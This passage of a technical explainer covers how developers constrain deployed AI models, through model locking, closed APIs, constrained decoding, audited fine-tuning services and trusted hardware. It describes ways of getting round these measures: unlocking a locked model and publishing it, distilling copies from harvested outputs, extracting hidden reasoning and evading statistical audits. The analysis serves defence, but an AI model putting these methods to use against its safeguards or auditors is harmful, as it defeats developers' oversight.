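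The developer sets the new layers' weights much as Goldstein and colleagues did, first training each chain to imitate its block and then training the whole model to match the original's predictions. The replacement is a different network with no inverse hidden beside it, so a holder cannot cancel it with a short calculation, whereas they can cancel SpecDef that way.

### What it means to lock a model

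Sakamoto and colleagues also give a formal definition of *model locking*. Let $f$ be the original model and $g$ the published one. Let $C_T(g\to p)$ be the lowest cost, in GPU-hours, of getting from $g$ to performance $p$ on task $T$ by any method. The model is locked with factor $\kappa>1$ and tolerance $\varepsilon>0$ if

$$\mathcal{L}(g)<\mathcal{L}(f)+\varepsilon\quad\text{for every task}$$

$$C_T(g\to p)\ \ge\ \kappa\,C_T(f\to p)\quad\text{for every task } T \text{ and target } p$$

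The first condition requires that locking increase the model's error, $\mathcal{L}$, only slightly. The second requires that adapting the locked model take at least $\kappa$ times the resources needed to adapt the unlocked one. The definition assumes that attackers know exactly how the lock works but lack the resources to train a comparable model from scratch or distil one from the locked model's outputs.

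The second condition covers every task and every method, including methods nobody has thought of, so experiments can refute a claimed $\kappa$ but not prove it. The paper proves that an attacker needs more resources as $d/r$ grows, but only if the attacker stores every intermediate result and trains in the ordinary way.

The first condition is also hard to meet in practice. Locking lowered Qwen3's MMLU score from 40.3% to 36.8% for the 0.6-billion-weight model and from 73.0% to 58.1% for the 8-billion-weight model. Sakamoto and colleagues blame a fixed training budget, which gave the larger model less training for its size, and their lack of the data Qwen3's developer had trained it on. When they locked models they had trained themselves, scores fell by at most 1.7 points on the tests where those models did clearly better than guessing. Those models were too weak for MMLU to show a loss.

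Locking also slows a model down in ordinary use, because the thin layers have to be computed one after another. With software Apple wrote for the purpose, the locked 8-billion-weight model took 1.22 times as long as the original to process one text of 32,000 tokens, and 2.35 times as long to process the same amount split into short texts.

### How much harder training becomes

In the main test, Sakamoto and colleagues fine-tuned the locked and unlocked versions of Qwen3-0.6B on Wikipedia articles. The unlocked model reached the locked model's best result with 4.8 times fewer tokens. Recomputing intermediate results raises the locked model's arithmetic per token by a further third, so the ratio of total computation is

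$$4.8\times\tfrac43=6.4$$

They call this a floor because better software would not reduce it, though it applies to this way of training and not to every attack. The locked model never reached the unlocked model's best result.

Measured in time, the difference was 109-fold. This figure overstates the protection because it comes from unoptimized software, in which even running the locked model is slow. An attacker with efficient software would face a smaller difference, but according to Sakamoto and colleagues it would stay above 6.4-fold, because the backward half of training has to move far more data to and from memory than the forward half and so gains less from optimization.

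Other tasks gave smaller ratios. For models trained by Sakamoto and colleagues, the same calculation on Wikipedia text gave ratios between 3.1 and 4.2. On harmful question-and-answer data, the unlocked models needed 3.2 times fewer tokens at the smallest size but only 1.9 times fewer at 8 billion weights. The researchers measured how well the models predicted harmful answers, not how harmful the models' own answers became. On classifying film reviews as positive or negative, locked and unlocked models reached 90% accuracy in almost the same number of steps, so the main remaining difference was the longer time per step.

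Sakamoto and colleagues built versions of the locked models with 1 to 142 layers per block, and all of them levelled off at about the same loss, so the depth of the chain does not explain why these models learn less well. They conclude that the mismatch with an ordinary feed-forward block is responsible. A deeper chain still needs more memory and time whatever the weights, because those requirements follow from the graph. The poorer learning, however, was observed in experiments, and a better training recipe might reduce it.

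### Unlocking once for everyone

The strongest attack on DLR-Lock reverses it by putting ordinary feed-forward blocks back in. The attacker trains each block to imitate the chain it replaces, then trains the whole model to match the locked model's predictions. This avoids the resource-intensive step of training the locked model, which the attacker only has to run.

For Qwen3-0.6B, Sakamoto and colleagues needed $7.5\times10^{18}$ arithmetic operations to do this, compared with $6.3\times10^{18}$ for the locking itself. The two figures are close because the jobs are nearly the same, with the old and new parts exchanged. Recovery took about 50 times as much compute as their standard fine-tuning run on the unlocked model, and they regard this as a lower bound because the recovered model was still improving. They had also given the attacker the data used for the locking. With other web text,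 recovery was less efficient at every amount of compute they tried.

Based on the figures from the main test, unlocking the model saves computation only after about 45 adaptations, so nobody would do it to adapt a model once. It saves time after fewer adaptations, because the locked model is also slow to train. But an attacker needs to unlock the model only once and can then publish the result, which everyone else can fine-tune with the usual amount of computation. The lock therefore fails if even one user in a thousand is determined enough to remove it. For a model this small, the $7.5\times10^{18}$ operations required would probably take one high-end GPU less than a day. Unlocking a large model would take much more computation, but so would locking it.

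Until someone unlocks the model, honest users have as much difficulty adapting it as attackers do, because DLR-Lock, like SpecDef, hinders training on any data. Sakamoto and colleagues present this as a strength, since an attacker cannot get around it by choosing a different harmful dataset.

Locking multiplies the effort needed to change a model by a factor $\kappa$, but only while people keep using the locked graph. It does not guarantee what the model will do.

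## Closed APIs, where the provider runs the model

Every defence described so far fails once someone with the weights runs them in a different graph. A provider can avoid this by keeping the weights on its own computers and selling access through a closed API.

### What the customer controls

A typical request to a language model goes through five steps:

1. The customer sends a prompt, perhaps with settings such as a maximum length or a *temperature*. The software divides every token's score by the temperature, so a low value favours the likeliest tokens.
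2. The provider's filters may screen the prompt, and its software may add instructions.
3. The provider runs graph $A$ with weights $w^*$ to score the possible next tokens.
4. The provider's decoding software picks a token. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the answer is complete.
5. Filters may screen the answer before the provider sends it.

The customer controls only the first step, and the provider decides which settings to offer. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven API providers in March 2025. Seven gave customers full control of the usual decoding settings, and four gave partial control.

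Because the customer cannot change $A$, its structural guarantees hold for every response as long as the provider keeps running it. But the guarantees must also account for the settings the customer can change. Suppose a constraint layer caps each token's probability at 90%, and the software applies the temperature afterwards. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 squares both and rescales them, raising the first to 98.8%. The provider therefore has to place the constraint after the last step the customer can adjust.

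### Constrained decoding

*Constrained decoding* is a structural guarantee that providers already sell. It makes a model's answer fit a format that other software can read. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the documentation for the company's Claude models, explains how it works. The customer sends a *schema*, which lists the fields an answer must have and the type of each. Anthropic's software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may come next, and the model can then pick only tokens that the grammar allows. If $G$ is the set of allowed tokens and $p_i$ is the model's probability for token $i$, the new probability is

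$$p_i'=\frac{p_i}{\sum_{j\in G}p_j}\ \text{ if } i\in G,\qquad p_i'=0\ \text{ otherwise}$$

Suppose a field must be "true" or "false", and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 70%, "true" 24% and "false" 6%. The grammar rules out "Yes", so "true" rises to 80% and "false" to 20%. A model with random weights would also have to answer "true" or "false", though its choice would mean nothing.

OpenAI's *Structured outputs* promises that responses will always fit the schema. Anthropic lists three exceptions to its own guarantee. A refusal takes precedence over the schema, an answer that reaches the maximum length may be incomplete, and words from a fixed list may be capitalized differently.

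The guarantee does not cover number ranges. If a customer requires a value of at least 100, Anthropic's programming library removes that limit from the schema, mentions it in the field's description and, in most versions, checks the answer afterwards on the customer's machine. The API guarantees that the value is a whole number, but only the model's training makes it likely to be at least 100. A customer who needs a firm limit could list every permitted number, because the grammar enforces such lists.

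The customer chooses the schema and can leave it out, so constrained decoding protects the customer's software from malformed answers but does not protect other people from a customer who misuses the model. To use it as a safeguard, a provider would have to impose its own grammar on every request. Even then, the grammar would control only the form of the answer, so a medical record with a lethal dose in the correct field would still fit the schema.

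### What customers do with the output

The guarantee covers only the API's response, not what a customer computes from it. If an API's output always lies between −1 and 1, a customer can still multiply it by 5, turning a response of −0.8 into −4. This has the same effect as adding an operation to the end of the graph, but the customer doesn't need access to the graph or the weights. If the number controls a motor and the limit matters for safety, the motor's controller has to enforce the limit too.

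Customers can also combine responses that each look ordinary into something harmful. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of fake dating apps that sent about 2.36 million messages through Claude in two weeks. The apps showed users roughly three AI personas for every real person and charged for continued conversation. Claude's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-playing service, and according to Anthropic, neither the deception nor the charges were visible in any single exchange. The operators used other companies' models to suggest replies and make pictures, so no single provider handled the whole operation.

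### Copies trained on the responses

Distillation needs only a model's responses, which an API supplies. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, it had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese companies. It counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July in the largest campaign, which it attributed to Alibaba.

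The NSA, CISA and FBI make similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six companies and lists Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models among the targets. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes operators who extracted a model's hidden reasoning, which it writes before its final answer. They manipulated their conversations with the model, without breaking encryption or getting into a database.

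All of these accounts come from the companies being copied or from their government. They are good evidence that people have harvested responses on a huge scale, but the number of exchanges doesn't show how much they improved a copy.

The copies acquire much of the original model's general ability. Anthropic found in its own experiments that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the harvested exchanges contain little about those subjects. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that copiers can reproduce abilities "without necessarily replicating the accompanying safety measures". Anthropic wrote in February that copies were unlikely to keep its safeguards and in September, more strongly, that the safeguards do not transfer.

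Which is right depends on the safeguard. Filters are separate programs, so a copier who trains on responses never obtains them. Refusals do appear in the responses, and a copy could learn them, but the copier can leave them out of the training data. A structural guarantee does not carry over because the copy has its own graph. Suppose the provider's model returns its input, capped to lie between −1 and 1:

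$$f(x)=\min(\max(x,-1),\,1)$$

A copier who sends only inputs between −1 and 1 always gets the input back. The one-weight model $y=ax$ fits these responses exactly when $a=1$. But for an input of 3, the original returns 1 and the copy returns 3.

Providers can make their models harder to copy by releasing less. Claude now shows summaries of its reasoning, and OpenAI also hides the exact text. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises figures from OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against the later GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also found that small models learned coding and defensive security work better from exact reasoning than from summaries.

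Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data copiers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. That cut would still leave a campaign as large as the one attributed to Alibaba with between 1.5 and 15 million exchanges. Anthropic's research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns had harvested, and learning theory can bound how many answers are enough. Copiers also move to easier targets. Anthropic says that the developer Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

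### Stolen weights

A thief who obtains the weights doesn't need to train a copy. They can do everything the holder of an open-weight model can, and if they publish the weights, so can everyone else.

A stolen API key is much less serious in this respect. Anthropic describes criminals who used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. They could send queries at the victim's expense, but the provider still ran the model, so they could not alter its graph.

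An API can also leak part of the weights. A language model's last layer multiplies a table $U$ by a list of numbers $h$ to get the scores. If $h$ has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, every list of 100,000 scores is a combination of the same 4,096 columns of $U$. Someone who collects a few thousand complete lists can work out how long $h$ is and which lists of scores the model can produce. This does not reveal $U$, because inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between $U$ and $h$, as in the symmetry described earlier, would leave every score unchanged. The other layers also stay secret, so this is far from enough to run the model. Cai and colleagues report that researchers reconstructed complete scores using a setting that let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, and several major providers then removed or restricted that setting.

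### Changes the customer cannot see

A closed API constrains customers but not the provider, which can edit the graph, switch off a constraint layer or run a different model. Some providers appear to have substituted another model. Anthropic reports that Moonshot, which sells access to its own Kimi models, silently forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and returned Claude's answers as Kimi's. Anthropic says DeepSeek also did this to some of its customers.

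Resellers have a more obvious motive to swap models, since a cheaper one raises their profit. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, and found 17 of them used across 187 academic papers. The researchers tested 24 models sold by three of the services by comparing the style of their answers with that of known models. Eleven failed this identity check, and three more differed substantially from the official version. On a test of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through the official API and about 37% through the shadow APIs.

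Customers can check some guarantees without knowing which model they are using. A few lines of code can confirm that a number lies between −1 and 1 or that an answer fits its schema. Other guarantees are about how many responses relate to each other. A bank that buys credit scores can test whether postcode affects the scores by sending two applications that differ only in postcode, but it cannot try every pair. To verify guarantees like this, customers need evidence about the model itself.

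### Statistical audits

Auditors have difficulty detecting substitution from the text an API returns. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell models from their quantized versions, but the classifiers did no better than chance. Asking a model its name fails because the provider can instruct it to give another. A provider can also recognise standard test questions and send only those to the real model. Comparing answers directly fails too. When Cai and colleagues requested each model's most likely answer to 100 questions, no provider's output exactly matched what the same model produced on the researchers' own machines, probably because of differences in software and in how graphics processors do arithmetic.

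*API-TAIL* (2026) presents a more sensitive test, for providers that send only some requests to a cheaper model. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and measures how surprising it finds each response. If $s_t$ is the surprise at token $t$ (minus the logarithm of its probability), $H_t$ the average surprise the model expects there and $\sigma_t^2$ the variance, the response's score is

$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t\sigma_t^2}}$$

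Suppose a response has 20 tokens, and at each position the claimed model gives one token a 90% chance and another 10%. The claimed model would pick the unlikely token about twice, and a response with exactly two has $z=0$. A response with eight has $z\approx4.5$, which suggests that another model wrote it.

Honest providers use different temperatures and hidden instructions, which make all their responses either more surprising or less surprising. The auditor therefore first finds the temperature at which the scores average about zero, then counts the responses with $z$ above 3 and compares that count with the counts the real model produces under a range of honest settings.

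With 200 requests, which cost under 16 cents, the test wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When a cheaper model answered 10% of requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and request type. It did badly when the substitute was one particular deployment of the previous version of the same model. With ordinary user requests, it never detected that substitution when the substitute answered 10% of requests, and detected it only 7% of the time when the substitute answered 25%.

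The auditor needs the claimed model's weights, so the public can use *API-TAIL* only on open-weight models. A regulator could use it on a closed model if the provider supplied a reference copy. Even then, the test might miss the removal of a safeguard that rarely changes a response. If a constraint layer changes one response in 10,000, a sample of 200 has only a 2% chance of including one it would have changed.

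### Proofs that a particular model ran

Cryptography offers a stronger check. The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a short string computed from the weights that it cannot later match to different ones. With each response $y$ to an input $x$, it sends a proof that

$$y=f(A,w)(x)\ \text{ for the committed } w$$

A *zero-knowledge* proof shows this without revealing anything else about the weights.

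Such proofs rely on the fact that checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Suppose someone claims that $Y=XW$, where each table has 4,096 rows and columns. Multiplying the tables directly takes about 69 billion multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random list of numbers $r$ and test whether

$$Yr=X(Wr)$$

This takes about 50 million. A single wrong entry in $Y$ changes the left side unless the matching number in $r$ is zero. In this simple version, the checker has to know $W$. Zero-knowledge proofs use similar but more elaborate tests on numbers that the provider has committed to but not shown.

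The provider has to run the model and also build a proof covering every operation. A model with 8 billion weights performs roughly 8 billion multiplications for each token it reads or writes. Cai and colleagues judged the overhead substantial for large language models and left such proofs out of their tests, which focused on methods that were already practical. Attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of what it is running, adds much less overhead but requires trust in the hardware's maker.

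Structural guarantees suit these proofs. The lender in the earlier example could publish its graph and keep the weights secret, and customers could still check that more savings never lower a score. If the property were learned, a proof that certain secret weights ran would give customers little assurance unless someone trustworthy had tested those weights.

The commitment is still necessary. With the weights used earlier, 2.01 for income and 0.50 for savings, an applicant with one unit of each scores 2.51. If the lender switched the income weight to 1 for the next applicant, someone with the same income and two units of savings would score only 2.00. Each set of weights satisfies the guarantee on its own, but switching between them breaks it because the applicant with more savings gets the lower score.

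The proof also has to cover everything that affects the response. If it covers only the model's scores, the provider can still change the decoding or the filters.

### What users give up

Customers of an API have to trust the provider with their data, while people who run an open-weight model can work offline and keep their data on their own machines. Anthropic states in its documentation that it does not need to store prompts or answers to provide structured outputs, but that it keeps the schema for up to 24 hours after its last use and that customers should not put health information in it. Customers cannot directly verify such promises. When Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded requests to Claude, they passed on passwords and internal company documents that their customers had not meant for Anthropic.

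Open weights also allow inspection. A hospital can read the graph to confirm that a maximum dose is in place, test the model as often as it likes and keep the same version for years. It can be surer of the safeguard than an API customer, even though it could remove the safeguard. Closed providers have been making inspection harder to prevent copying. O'Shei objects that users pay for the reasoning tokens that OpenAI hides, and that reasoning is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. Token probabilities help auditors identify a model, but they also help copiers imitate it. In Cai and colleagues' comparison, OpenAI returned the probabilities of up to 20 tokens at each step and Anthropic returned none.

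Finally, API customers depend on the provider's prices, rules and survival. OpenAI does not offer its API in China, Russia or Iran, and Anthropic can require customers to verify their identity when it suspects abuse. These restrictions help limit large-scale copying, but Zhang and colleagues found that high prices and regional bans also drive researchers to shadow APIs. Those researchers cannot inspect the model as they could with open weights, and they have no assurance that the official provider's safeguards apply. Four of the 17 shadow APIs in the study had shut down by the time it appeared.

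## Fine-tuning services that keep the architecture fixed

A closed API gives every customer the same model, which may not suit a hospital's record format or a lender's house style. Several providers therefore also fine-tune models for individual customers. The providers run these models on their own machines and control the computational graph.

### What the customer sends

A typical job in OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* runs as follows:

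1. The customer writes at least ten examples, each with a prompt and the answer the model should give, and uploads them in a file.
2. The customer names a base model and starts the job.
3. OpenAI trains the model on the examples, which can take minutes or hours.
4. OpenAI gives the customer an ID for the tuned model, which the customer puts in ordinary API requests.

The customer can adjust a few training settings. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* lists three main ones: the number of examples per step, the size of each step, and the number of passes through the data. Microsoft trains a LoRA adapter rather than the whole model. Google Cloud's *Tuning API* also lets the customer choose the adapter size. None of these settings removes or reorders an operation in the original graph.

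When it is easier to grade answers than to write examples, the customer can send prompts and a *reward function*, a program that scores answers. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* explains that the model generates several answers to each prompt, the function scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

Google Cloud accepts up to 16 reward functions at once for its Gemini models. A function can compare an answer with a reference, have a Gemini model grade it, run the customer's own Python code or send the answer to a web address the customer has set up. The customer's code receives an answer and returns a number, so it never runs inside the model.

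OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new customers on May 7, 2026, and the remaining customers will no longer be able to start jobs from January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models.

### Same graph, new weights

In the earlier notation, the service takes the customer from $f(A,w^*)$ to $f(A,w')$. A structural guarantee of $A$ holds whatever data the customer sends, but training can remove a learned property. AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* treats the loss of even basic skills such as reasoning as a risk of further training. Refusals are also learned in training, so further training can remove them too.

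Suppose a model recommends a dose in milligrams, and its last operation is

$$\text{dose}=10\,\sigma(z)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $z$ comes from the rest of the network. For one patient $z=-1.39$, which gives 2 mg. A customer then sends examples that all recommend 12 mg. Training pushes $z$ up, and the dose rises to 9.53 mg at $z=3$ and 9.98 mg at $z=6$, but it cannot exceed 10.

The patient's dose is still within the maximum, but it is now five times the original. The customer's data can still move the model anywhere inside the permitted range, so the guarantee is useful only to the extent that the range is safe.

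### Screening the data and testing the result

Providers check for changes in learned behaviour at several points. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written for GPT-4 and GPT-4o models, Microsoft scans the customer's examples for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm before training. If it finds too much harmful content, the job fails and the customer learns which categories caused the failure. After training, Microsoft simulates conversations with the tuned model and blocks deployment if harmful answers are too frequent. Customers cannot change the thresholds.

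OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, including threats, advice on illegal acts and sexual content involving minors. If too many answers in any category fail, it blocks the model and tells the customer which categories failed.

The scan before training checks for harmful content, so it would miss harmless data that can accidentally weaken the model's refusals. Testing the tuned model can catch this damage but, like the audits described earlier, can miss rare failures. Providers also set thresholds that allow some failures.

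The categories cover harms that matter to almost every customer, but not rules such as a hospital's maximum dose or a lender's requirement that more savings never lower a score. OpenAI advises customers to run their own evaluations. A customer who relied on training rather than a structural guarantee to enforce such a rule would have to repeat those evaluations after every fine-tuning job.

Some monitoring continues after deployment. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes classifiers that screen for harmful content, without human review, while customers use their tuned models. This could catch behaviour that a single test missed, but it works only while Amazon runs the model.

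### Where the constraint has to sit

A provider can keep the graph fixed and still have no guarantee, if its engineers put the constraint in the training procedure. Suppose the lender from the earlier example stores the savings weight $w$ as a plain number and adds a penalty for negative values. If a customer's data fit best at $w=-1$, training minimises

$$\tfrac12(w+1)^2+\tfrac12\lambda\,\min(w,0)^2$$

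where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The minimum is at

$$w=-\frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda=9$ the weight ends at $-0.1$, and with $\lambda=99$ at $-0.01$. A stronger penalty shrinks the violation, but no finite penalty removes it. A good starting value helps even less, since a weight that starts at 0.50 with no penalty moves to $-1$.

The engineers could instead reset any negative weight to zero after every training step. That works while the provider does all the training, but the reset is part of the training program, so it does not protect weights that other software changes later.

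Adapters create another problem, because the usual kind adds its values to weights that have already been computed. In the lender's model, the graph computes the savings weight as $e^v$ with $v=-0.7$. Suppose training gives an adapter the value $-0.8$. The table shows the effect of adding this value at different points.

| Treatment of the adapter | Savings weight | After further training |
|---|---|---|
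| Added inside the exponential | $e^{-0.7-0.8}\approx0.22$ | Always positive |
| Added after the exponential | $e^{-0.7}-0.8\approx-0.30$ | Can be negative |
| Added inside, with the result then saved as a plain number | 0.22 | Can be negative |

An adapter inside the exponential takes more memory to serve than an ordinary one. Thinking Machines' *Convert to PEFT LoRA Adapter* explains that ordinary adapters let a company keep one copy of a base model and swap in a small adapter for each customer. This works because the graph computes the base output $Wx$ and the adapter output $BAx$ separately, then adds them. With the adapter inside an exponential, the software must compute a full new weight matrix for each customer. Providers therefore have a practical reason to prefer constraints on a model's final output, since every adapter in the earlier layers acts before such a constraint.

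The provider must also keep adapters off any frozen classifier that a guarantee depends on.

### Merging and quantization

After training, engineers often *merge* an adapter into the base model so that any standard software can run the result. Thinking Machines' *Merge into a HuggingFace Model* gives the usual formula:

$$W_{\text{merged}}=W_{\text{base}}+\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

Here $r$ is the adapter's inner width and $\alpha$ is a scaling number. If $BA=-0.4$, $\alpha=32$ and $r=16$, the adapter contributes $-0.8$.

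For the lender's model, the engineers have to apply this formula to the stored number $v$, which becomes $-1.5$, and keep the exponential in the graph. If they apply it to the finished weight instead, they get $-0.30$, even if the adapter was in the right place during training. Saving the finished weight of 0.22 without the exponential is safe only until the next round of training. That may come soon, because both Google Cloud and Microsoft let customers tune a model they have already tuned.

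The rounding in quantization can break a constraint. Rounding $v$ keeps $e^v$ positive, because $e^v$ is positive for any $v$. But suppose a graph turns three stored numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, so a score can never exceed the applicant's largest input. If the weights are 0.36, 0.36 and 0.28, rounding them to one decimal place gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 1.1. An applicant whose inputs are all 1 then scores 1.1. Rounding the stored numbers instead and leaving the rescaling in the graph avoids this, apart from tiny floating-point errors.

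### Customers who write their own training loop

Some newer services give customers far more control over training. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* lets them write the *training loop*, the program that decides what data the model sees, how to measure its error and when to update its weights. Customers run this program on an ordinary computer, and Thinking Machines does the heavy computation. They can train only LoRA adapters.

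This sounds as if it might open up the graph, but it does not. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* describes how a customer's own formula for the error works:

1. The customer sends text, and the server runs the model and returns the logarithm of the probability it gave each target token.
2. The customer's program calculates the error from those numbers, and how fast the error would change with each of them.
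3. The program sends these rates to the server, which runs the model again and uses them to work out how to change the adapter.

Suppose the error is the square of the log-probability, and the log-probability of one token is $-2$. The error is 4 and its rate of change is $2\times(-2)=-4$. The server receives only the $-4$, not the formula. Running the model twice increases the computation by half.

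A custom error formula gives a customer more influence over $w'$ than a file of examples does, and it can omit any penalty the provider would have wanted. But it produces only new weights for the provider's graph, so a structural guarantee still holds. Fireworks AI's *Loss Functions* describes a similar feature that accepts any differentiable error formula. Of the four kinds of access listed earlier, such a feature by itself counts as supplying training data.

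### Customers who can download the result

Tinker's customers can also export the tuned weights. Thinking Machines' *tinker checkpoint* documents one command that downloads them and another that uploads the adapter to Hugging Face. The customer can then run the weights in any computational graph, so the structural guarantee no longer holds.

Downloading weights from Tinker gives customers little new power over the graph, because the base models are already open-weight. These include Thinking Machines' own model, Inkling, whose full weights are on Hugging Face and which customers can also tune on Tinker, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) sets conditions for using the company's published weights and modified versions of them, but these contract terms do not stop the software from running.

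Baseten, which sells a comparable service called Loops, also lets customers run individual training steps and download the results. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, which covers the older version of the company's portal, states that customers can delete a model tuned for the serverless service but cannot download it.

Amazon's position is less clear. AWS invites customers to write their own training loop and tells them that custom models stay in their own AWS account. It offers both Ergo, which Amazon (2026) released with open weights on December 1, and the closed Nova models. Whether customers can change Nova's graph depends on whether they can read the files in that account. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock inference* describes a route in which the tuned model passes from managed storage to the service that runs it. If that is the only route, customers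 can send queries and supply training data but cannot change the graph.

| Service | Tuned weights | Kinds of access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI runs them | Queries, training data |
| Google Cloud, Gemini models | Google runs them | Queries, training data |
| Microsoft, serverless | No download | Queries, training data |
| AWS, Bedrock | Amazon runs them | Queries, training data |
| AWS, Nova Forge | In the customer's AWS account | Queries, training data; all four if the customer can read the files |
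| Thinking Machines, Tinker | Download | All four |
| Baseten, Loops | Download | All four |

The table shows what each service provides, but customers can get some of the models elsewhere. Microsoft's and Amazon's services both include open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. A customer could download the original version of one of these models, remove a constraint from it, and repeat the tuning outside the service.

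A provider with a closed base model could safely release the adapter alone, since it is just a few thin matrices that do nothing useful without the model they modify. A customer could inspect the adapter or keep it as a record of the tuning, but would still have to send every request to the provider's graph. Releasing the merged model would also give the customer the base weights, with the tuning already added.

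## Hardware that runs only an approved model

A hospital that cannot send patient records to another company's computers needs a model on its own machines. But if the developer supplies ordinary weights, the hospital can run them in any computational graph. Special hardware offers a possible compromise in which the hospital owns the machine, but only a program the developer has approved can read the weights.

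The hardware is a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a part of a processor that isolates code and data even from the machine's owner. An owner normally controls a machine through its operating system, which can read any program's memory. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that the processor blocks the operating system from reading a TEE's memory, and that many designs also encrypt that memory.

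### From an encrypted file to a running model

*Attestation* is a signed statement by the hardware of exactly which code it is running. A developer can use it to decide which machines receive the key to a file of encrypted weights:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and publishes the encrypted file. Anyone can copy the file, but only the developer has the key.
2. The machine's owner starts the approved program, which contains graph $A$, inside a TEE. The processor computes a *measurement* of the program, a short string that changes if any of the code changes.
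3. The processor signs the measurement with a secret attestation key, and the machine sends the result to the developer's server. A certificate from the processor's manufacturer shows that the attestation key belongs to a genuine chip.
4. The server checks the signature and compares the measurement with the approved one. If they match, it sends the decryption key in a form that only this TEE can read.
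5. The TEE decrypts the weights and runs them in $A$. The owner supplies inputs and receives outputs but never sees the weights.

*Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same sequence to deliver models to laptops and phones. After delivery, the device doesn't need to contact the server again, so the owner's data can stay on the device.

Suppose the last step of $A$ caps the recommended dose at 10 mg. If the owner deletes the cap from the program, the measurement changes and the server withholds the key. The owner can still start the altered program, but it cannot decrypt the file.

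A matching measurement confirms only which program started, so a badly designed program can still pass if it was approved. If an approved program built its graph from a separate configuration file, as Hugging Face's Transformers library does, and accepted any configuration, the owner could change the graph by editing that file, without changing the measurement. The measurement therefore has to cover the configuration too, or the program has to accept only one configuration. A program that can export the weights on command would be equally unsuitable.

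A TEE can also let someone change the weights without changing the graph. The approved program could accept an adapter from the hospital and add it to the hidden weights. If $A$'s structural guarantee covers adapters, it would still hold. The developer might have to restrict the adapters, though, because a carefully chosen one could make the outputs reveal the hidden weights.

### No readable copy anywhere else

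All of this works only if no readable copy of the weights exists outside the TEE, because someone with a readable copy doesn't need the key. A developer therefore cannot use TEEs to regain control of weights that are already public. Meta could sell a protected version of Llama 3.1 8B with a built-in constraint, but anyone who disliked the constraint could download the original.

The condition has to hold on every machine that receives the key. If each of 1,000 machines independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is

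$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 63\%$$

One leak is enough, because whoever extracts the weights can publish them.

Even without a leak, the owner can, like an API customer, process the model's outputs afterwards or distil a copy of the model from them.

### Whole models inside protected processors

The most direct design puts the entire model in a TEE. Large models need GPUs, so the protected area has to include them. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a *confidential computing* mode for this purpose. The GPU provides its own attestation, and the hardware encrypts data travelling between the main processor and the GPU or between GPUs.

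Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models on one server with confidential computing switched on and off. They found that it reduced a large model's output speed by 1.5–3% with well-configured software, but output speed on a single GPU fell by 35–39% with a popular serving program in its standard form. Both work at Confidential.ai, so they probably have an interest in reporting a small slowdown.

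Much of that difference comes from how the main processor sends work to the GPU. Each instruction to start an operation took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. Asad and Grunseid built a test program that sends about 181 such instructions for every step of text generation. Protection made each step 2.4 times as long when the program sent them one at a time, but only 4% longer when it recorded the whole step in advance and sent it as a single instruction. The slowdown was harder to reduce in training, where it was 10–13% on eight GPUs because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted data.

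Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured larger losses on the H100, an older GPU, in Google's cloud. They recommend reserving 15–25% more capacity as a starting point. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that losses on the H200, a later version of the H100, shrink as inputs get longer and the software processes more requests together.

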